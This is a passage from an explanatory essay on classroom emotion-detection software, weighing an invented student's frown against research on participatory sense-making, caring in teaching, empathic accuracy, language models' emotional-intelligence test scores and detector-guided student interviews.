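If a more accurate detector never mistook worry or concentration for confusion, the teacher could rule out the last two stories in this table. But the label would still be correct for both the hard step and the badly worded question. A hint about common denominators would waste Mina's time if the problem were the wording, and it might convince her that she doesn't understand fractions when she does.

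### What the label leaves out

The word "confused" leaves out what the feeling is about, which Pekrun's control-value theory treats as part of the emotion. It also leaves out the cause, which can be different from what the feeling is about. Mina may feel confused about fractions when the cause is a number missing from the badly worded question. Her own report would then be sincere but still mislead the teacher.

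Her history matters too. She may frown at everything she reads. Or she may have failed the last three exercises and decided she is bad at mathematics, in which case a hint alone may not be enough.

So does her relationship with the person who responds. The Australian students who rated imaginary learning software felt more anxious about a visit from a teacher than about a hint on the screen. If Mina's teacher embarrassed her in front of the class last week, Mina may say she is fine whatever the problem is.

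Mina also cannot correct the reading. If a teacher asks whether she is stuck, she can answer that she is just thinking, and the mistake lasts a few seconds. A mistaken label on a dashboard can stay in her record for a year without her knowing.

Software can fill some of these gaps. It can record which question was on the screen and what Mina did last month, and it can compare students. If about three students in a class of 30 usually get the label on a question but 12 get it on question 7, that question probably has a problem, even if several of the labels are wrong. The relationship and the chance to correct a reading are harder to supply, because both need Mina to take part.

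### Understanding as a joint activity

Some philosophers think that understanding another person consists mostly of taking part in interaction with them. In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) object to theories in which a detached observer works out someone else's mind as if it were a scientific problem. They call this the *Rear Window* approach, after Hitchcock's film about a man who watches his neighbours from his flat.

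Their alternative starts from *sense-making*, the activity by which a living being finds things significant for itself. When two people interact, each affects the other's sense-making, and together they can reach meanings that neither would have reached alone. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this *participatory sense-making*. It requires two agents who both regulate the contact between them and keep their autonomy. Two people discussing a sponge are interacting socially in this sense, unlike two people who warm each other at a crowded bus stop.

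One of their examples is a game of charades. A player who has to mime "window" draws a square in the air, and the others guess "box" and "picture". He adds an opening movement, and they guess "cupboard". He can tell they have understood the opening part, so he mimes pushing the window outwards and leaning out, and they get it. Each wrong guess helps because he can respond to it. A system that labels Mina's frown makes one guess, and she can't correct it because she never hears it.

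In another example, babies and their mothers interacted through a pair of television screens. When the researchers replaced the live picture of the mother with a recording from earlier in the same session, the babies became seriously upset. The mother's face was as expressive as before, but it no longer responded to the baby.

Timing can also change what people mean. On a video call with a short delay, one speaker praises a presentation, hears nothing for a moment and takes the silence for disagreement. She then weakens her praise, and her colleague gives a lukewarm reply, though neither intended to criticise the presentation. Software that labelled that reply as indifference would not account for how the conversation had produced it.

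The theory rests more on illustrations than on evidence. The closest thing to a test is an experiment in which two blindfolded people moved cursors along a shared line and felt a touch whenever their cursor met something. Each had to find the other among decoys, one of which copied the other person's movements exactly. They succeeded, although neither could tell the person from the copy by touch. Each scanned back and forth over whatever they met, and the contact lasted only when the other person was scanning too. This shows that two people can solve a problem together that neither solves alone, but finding someone on a line is much simpler than understanding why they are frowning.

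De Jaegher and Di Paolo also accept that people can learn something by watching. They place observation at the low end of a scale of participation, and hold that people develop the ability to observe others by interacting with them. *Enactive Intersubjectivity*, which builds on their paper, similarly contrasts "snapshot" judgements with understanding that develops from moment to moment. On this view, a teacher who glances across the room and correctly sees that Mina is only thinking is drawing on earlier conversations with her.

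### Caring and noticing

The philosopher Nel Noddings reached a similar position from ethics. *The caring relation in teaching* (Noddings, 2012) describes caring as a relation to which both people contribute. The carer pays attention to find out what the other person is experiencing. Her motives then begin to shift towards that person's needs, and she responds. Finally, the other person shows that the care has reached them, perhaps by nodding or going back to work with more energy. Without this last step there is no caring relation, however hard the carer has tried.

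Noddings distinguishes *expressed needs* from *assumed needs*. A school assumes that students need to learn fractions, and a tutoring program is built on the assumption that a confused student needs help with the current step. Mina's expressed need might be for someone to correct the question, or to leave her alone. In *Caring in Education*, Noddings writes that a carer's attention is "not merely diagnostic", meaning that it does not simply measure the person against an ideal fixed in advance. An engagement score only measures the learner against such an ideal.

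Noddings doesn't think teachers should do whatever students want. If a student hates mathematics, the teacher still has to teach it, but may need to put it aside for a while and build trust first. Noddings suggests keeping teachers and classes together for about three years instead of one, which would also let teachers learn their students' histories, something an emotion label doesn't include.

This account of what good teaching ought to be is demanding. Noddings borrows the question "What are you going through?" from the philosopher Simone Weil, and a teacher with 35 students cannot ask it every time one of them frowns. The designers of classroom cameras are also responding to teachers' limited attention.

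Narang's *Can AI Tell How Well Teachers Notice?* defines *professional noticing* as attending to students' thinking, interpreting it and deciding what to do next. A teacher might see that Mina has read the question four times, interpret this as a problem with the wording, and decide to check the question. An emotion detector offers an interpretation without the observation behind it, so a teacher who wants to know whether the wording is the problem still has to go and look.

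*Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* (Schroeder, Husman and Hodges, 2025) examines a lesson by the American education researcher Deborah Ball in which children had to name the fraction marked by an arrow on a number line. The answer was 3/4, but one girl gave 7/8. Ball recognised a common mistake, counting all the marks on the line instead of starting from zero, and asked the girl to explain her reasoning to the class. Another girl interrupted to ask why she had chosen 7/8. This could have been mockery, but Ball took it as curiosity and didn't tell her off.

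In 88 seconds of this lesson, Ball counted 22 points at which she could have acted differently, or one every four seconds. A detector that labels emotions every 20 seconds would produce about four labels in that time. The labels would also be of little use for Ball's choices, since "confused" would not distinguish the mistake about counting marks from any other, and the second girl could smile out of curiosity or mockery.

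Schroeder and colleagues describe Ball's readings of both girls as accurate, but they cite no reports from the girls themselves. They found no study that compared teachers' inferences during a lesson with students' own reports of what they were thinking and feeling at the time. Expert teachers may be very good at these inferences, but nobody has measured their accuracy the way researchers measure the accuracy of detectors.

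Critics of emotional AI also question who gets to define a feeling. In *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey argued that designers' models of emotion should not count as ground truth about what people feel, and that the choice of model has ethical consequences. If the designers treat confusion as a deficit, a frown read as confusion lowers Mina's score. Andrew McStay's *Emotional AI and EdTech* (2020) questions whether the financial incentives of companies selling these systems match students' wellbeing. A company can sell a dashboard of emotion labels more easily than time for teachers to talk to students.

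### How well people read each other

These accounts set a high standard that people often fail to meet. In the AutoTutor recordings, other students' labels matched learners' own reports hardly better than chance. The psychologist William Ickes developed a more demanding test, which measures *empathic accuracy*, the ability to infer what someone else is thinking and feeling from moment to moment.

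In his method, two people are filmed having a conversation. One of them then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The other watches the recording with stops at the same places and writes down what they think their partner was thinking or feeling. In one common version, judges compare each pair of entries and give 0 points if they differ, 1 if they are similar and 2 if they are essentially the same. The score is the percentage of possible points earned.

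In a 2011 interview with Adrian Bye, *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, Ickes gave typical scores for inferring another person's thoughts. The baseline is about 5%, strangers score about 20% after a first conversation, and close friends score about 30%. If there are ten thoughts to infer, strangers earn about 4 of 20 points, which could mean they got two thoughts exactly right or four roughly right. Ickes said married couples do about as well as close friends, but in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged only 20% when inferring their partners' thoughts.

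A detector's 50% accuracy doesn't show that it reads people better than a friend does, because the detector chooses from a handful of categories, while the friend has to reconstruct a thought in words. If Mina reported thinking "It doesn't say how many people there are", an observer who wrote only "she was confused" would probably get one point at most. A correct emotion label could therefore still score badly on Ickes's test, because it leaves out most of the thought.

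Schroeder and colleagues list three things that research with this method has found to help: knowing the person, having accurate general knowledge about people in that situation, and using what the person says. Teachers have a version of each, because they see the same students for months, know the common mistakes, and can ask them questions.

Words help people infer a speaker's thoughts surprisingly well, given how much attention faces receive. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, describe earlier experiments in which people who only heard a recording inferred the speaker's thoughts about as well as people who also saw the video. Both groups did much better than people who saw the video without intelligible words. People who only read a transcript also did better than those who saw only the video. Most classroom cameras also record video without intelligible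 words, the condition in which people did worst.

Hodges and Kezer's own experiment asked 326 White American students to infer the thoughts of men from the Middle East during filmed interviews. Students whose guesses stayed close to what the men were saying were more accurate. Students who relied more on stereotypes were also more accurate. Hodges and Kezer had expected the opposite, and perhaps the stereotypes helped because they were less negative than expected. A detector works somewhat like a stereotype because it applies a generalisation about frowning people to Mina. The generalisation is useful to the extent that it is true, and it fails when she is an exception.

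Imagining a student's point of view without asking may not help a teacher understand the student. *Perspective Mistaking*, by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's point of view makes people's judgments more accurate, with tasks such as reading emotions from faces, spotting fake smiles and predicting a spouse's preferences. Instructing people to do this produced no consistent gain in accuracy, and if anything a small loss, although it sometimes made them more confident. Of 336 people given descriptions of such tests, 68% predicted that it would help. In the last experiment, talking to the other person did increase accuracy.

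Noddings explains that people who ask themselves "How would I feel?" tend to attribute their own feelings to the other person. For example, a teacher who always found fractions easy may imagine that Mina is bored.

Asking can also fail. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a vague question such as "Do you get it?" may not get a truthful answer, and that a student who feels anxious or out of place in mathematics may say "I don't know" to avoid being wrong in public. A question that is hard to answer with a yes, such as "What is this question asking you to do?", would be better. Mina's answer to it would reveal the missing number at once.

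### Language models and emotional intelligence tests

Language models have removed one of the older arguments against emotional AI, that computers know too little about emotions. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

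| What the test asks | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most effective action for someone in an unpleasant situation | 78% | 52% |
| Choose the emotion a person most likely feels | 78% | 60% |
| Choose the two emotions that fit a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| Choose helpful ways to think about one's own feelings at work | 86% | 56% |
| Choose how to respond to someone else's feelings at work | 75% | 45% |

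Every model beat the human average by more than one standard deviation. The comparison groups were mostly students and online workers, and a later group of 467 people averaged 62% on the same tests, two of which were shortened. The gap may be closer to 19 points than 25, which is still large. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably do at least as well.

Memorization may explain part of the result, because the full questions for at least three of the tests were already online. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and those 467 people found them as difficult on average as the originals, though the new version of one test was far too easy and another was much harder than the original. Even so, a model that can write such tests must have a good deal of general knowledge about which situations go with which feelings.

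Mina's teacher sees the feeling, or a sign of it, and has to find the cause. The tests leave out this step, which is the hard part. One question describes a man whose unpleasant supervisor leaves, and asks what he most likely feels. The expected answer is relief, and the question has already given the cause. A similar question about Mina might read: "Mina cannot answer because the exercise does not give the number of people. What does she most likely feel?" Almost anyone would choose "confused".

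The answers also describe typical people. The correct emotions come from a psychological theory about which judgements lead to which feelings. A real employee might regret the supervisor's departure because he had learned a lot from him, and a friend would find this out by asking, but the man in the question cannot reply. The tests also do not measure whether anybody feels better or learns more after receiving the chosen response.

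Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge much of this, noting that real conversations are often ambiguous and incomplete, that small changes in a prompt can disrupt a model's answers, and that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland. They argue that the results demonstrate *cognitive empathy*, meaning accurate reasoning about emotions, and leave aside whether a machine can share anyone's feelings. Cognitive empathy may be enough for giving advice about a situation that someone has fully described.

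### Whether a useful system has to understand

A nurse can use a thermometer to decide whom to examine first, even though it doesn't understand illness. An emotion detector might be useful in the same way, and then the objection that it doesn't understand Mina wouldn't matter. The objection would still apply to companies that advertise deeper understanding, but a school could ignore the advertising and look at the results.

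The harm done by misreading a frown depends on the response. Suppose 100 students are labelled "confused" because they frown. Of these, 25 are frowning at a hard step, 4 at a badly worded question, 10 because of troubles outside the lesson and 61 because they are concentrating, roughly the mixture in the invented class described earlier. An optional hint on the screen would suit the 25, and most of the others could ignore it. If the teacher walked over to all 100, she would interrupt 61 students who were working well.

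The strongest reply to the criticism of labels is that software can now do more than assign them. A tutor built on a language model can ask Mina what is holding her up. If she types that the question doesn't give the number of people, the tutor has the cause in her own words and can supply the number. If she replies that she is thinking, it can wait. If it has a record of earlier conversations, it can also take her history into account. This approach meets several of the objections, and it relies on words, the best evidence people have about each other's thoughts.

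Some students may find it easier to admit to a program than to a teacher that they are lost, as the Australian students' dislike of teacher visits suggests. But the program may ask and then misread the answer. The models that Cohn and colleagues tested on mathematics transcripts tended to diagnose a gap in understanding when the evidence was unclear. A program with this tendency would teach Mina about denominators when the problem was a badly worded question.

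By De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition, the exchange would not be a social interaction, because the participants must be autonomous. They count a system as autonomous only if it keeps itself going when it would otherwise run down, as living things do. But their definition doesn't tell a school whether Mina would learn less. A trial could test this by comparing a tutor that asks before helping with one that acts on the label alone, and both with a teacher.

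The quarrel at break is harder for a program to handle. If Mina tells the tutor about it, the tutor may reply sensibly, as the test results suggest. But it can't speak to the friend, change the seating or notice at lunch that Mina is sitting by herself. Someone also has to decide whether the tutor should pass on what she types, and Mina should know what they decided before she types it. A teacher also has to decide whether to pass on what students confide, but Mina can judge from experience what her teacher will do.

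### Letting a detector choose whom to ask

Some researchers use a detector to decide when to talk to a student, then rely on the conversation to understand the student. Jaclyn Ocumpaugh, one of the developers of BROMP, and her colleagues call this *data-driven classroom interviewing*. They developed it using the science program Betty's Brain.

Detectors search the log of students' actions for events of interest, ranging from a likely change of emotion to a first visit to a new part of the program. A server puts these events in a queue, with rare and important ones at the top and those from students who have just been interviewed further down. It removes events after a few minutes, such as three. An app shows the interviewer the student's ID and the event, and the interviewer decides whether to interview the student.

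The interviews last two to five minutes. The interviewer asks the student's permission each time and begins with an open question such as "What strategies are you using?" Starting with "Why did you ignore the instructions?" could make the student defensive and affect everything they say afterwards. If a student is very upset, the interviewer sends a teacher instead of doing the interview.

In this arrangement, a wrong label wastes a few minutes. If the detector flags Mina as confused when she is only concentrating, she can say so, and her answer can be used to check the detector. Nobody has to rely on the label to decide which of the four stories is true, because Mina can explain what happened.

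The method can't reach everyone, because one interviewer could hold only between 9 and 22 interviews in a 45-minute lesson, even with no time lost between them. If a detector raised 60 alerts, the interviewer would have to leave most of them unanswered. The detector would also direct the interviewer away from students it failed to flag, such as one who is lost but keeps clicking steadily. Interviewing a few students at random would reveal some of these cases and show how often the detector misses them.

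Researchers may also learn only about what they ask. A child who is upset about today's work may not mention that last week went well, and young children may struggle to describe their thinking at all. Interviewers who want neutral information avoid helping, since students tend to expect help from people in authority. A teacher who used the same alerts would be free to help and could correct the question on the spot.

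Tutoring software can collect explanations from more students by asking them to type. Researchers working on MathSpring, an online mathematics tutor, asked some students to rate their emotions on fixed scales and others to describe them in empty text boxes. They also asked the students why they felt that way. They used text boxes partly because a question such as "How frustrated are you?" may suggest a feeling the student did not already have.

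Several people then sorted the typed answers into categories. The emotions included boredom, and also annoyance, which is not on the usual list of learning-centred states. The reasons included success, failure, material that was too easy or too hard, and the website itself. With the reasons, one can distinguish a student bored because the work is too easy from one bored because it is too hard.

The explanations also suggested something a list of emotions would not have shown. Annoyance seemed to go with complaints about the website, so the software might have had faults. But students might also blame the website after getting several answers wrong. The researchers could not tell which was the case from the complaints alone, so they checked the log for what had happened just before and after each one. A student's explanation is evidence about the cause, but like Mina's belief that she was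 confused about fractions, it can be sincere and mistaken.

Other students left the box blank or typed that they didn't know. The researchers examined these responses as possible signs of disengagement, but a student might also skip the question to get on with the work. Even a system that asks students questions will sometimes have to guess why one hasn't answered.
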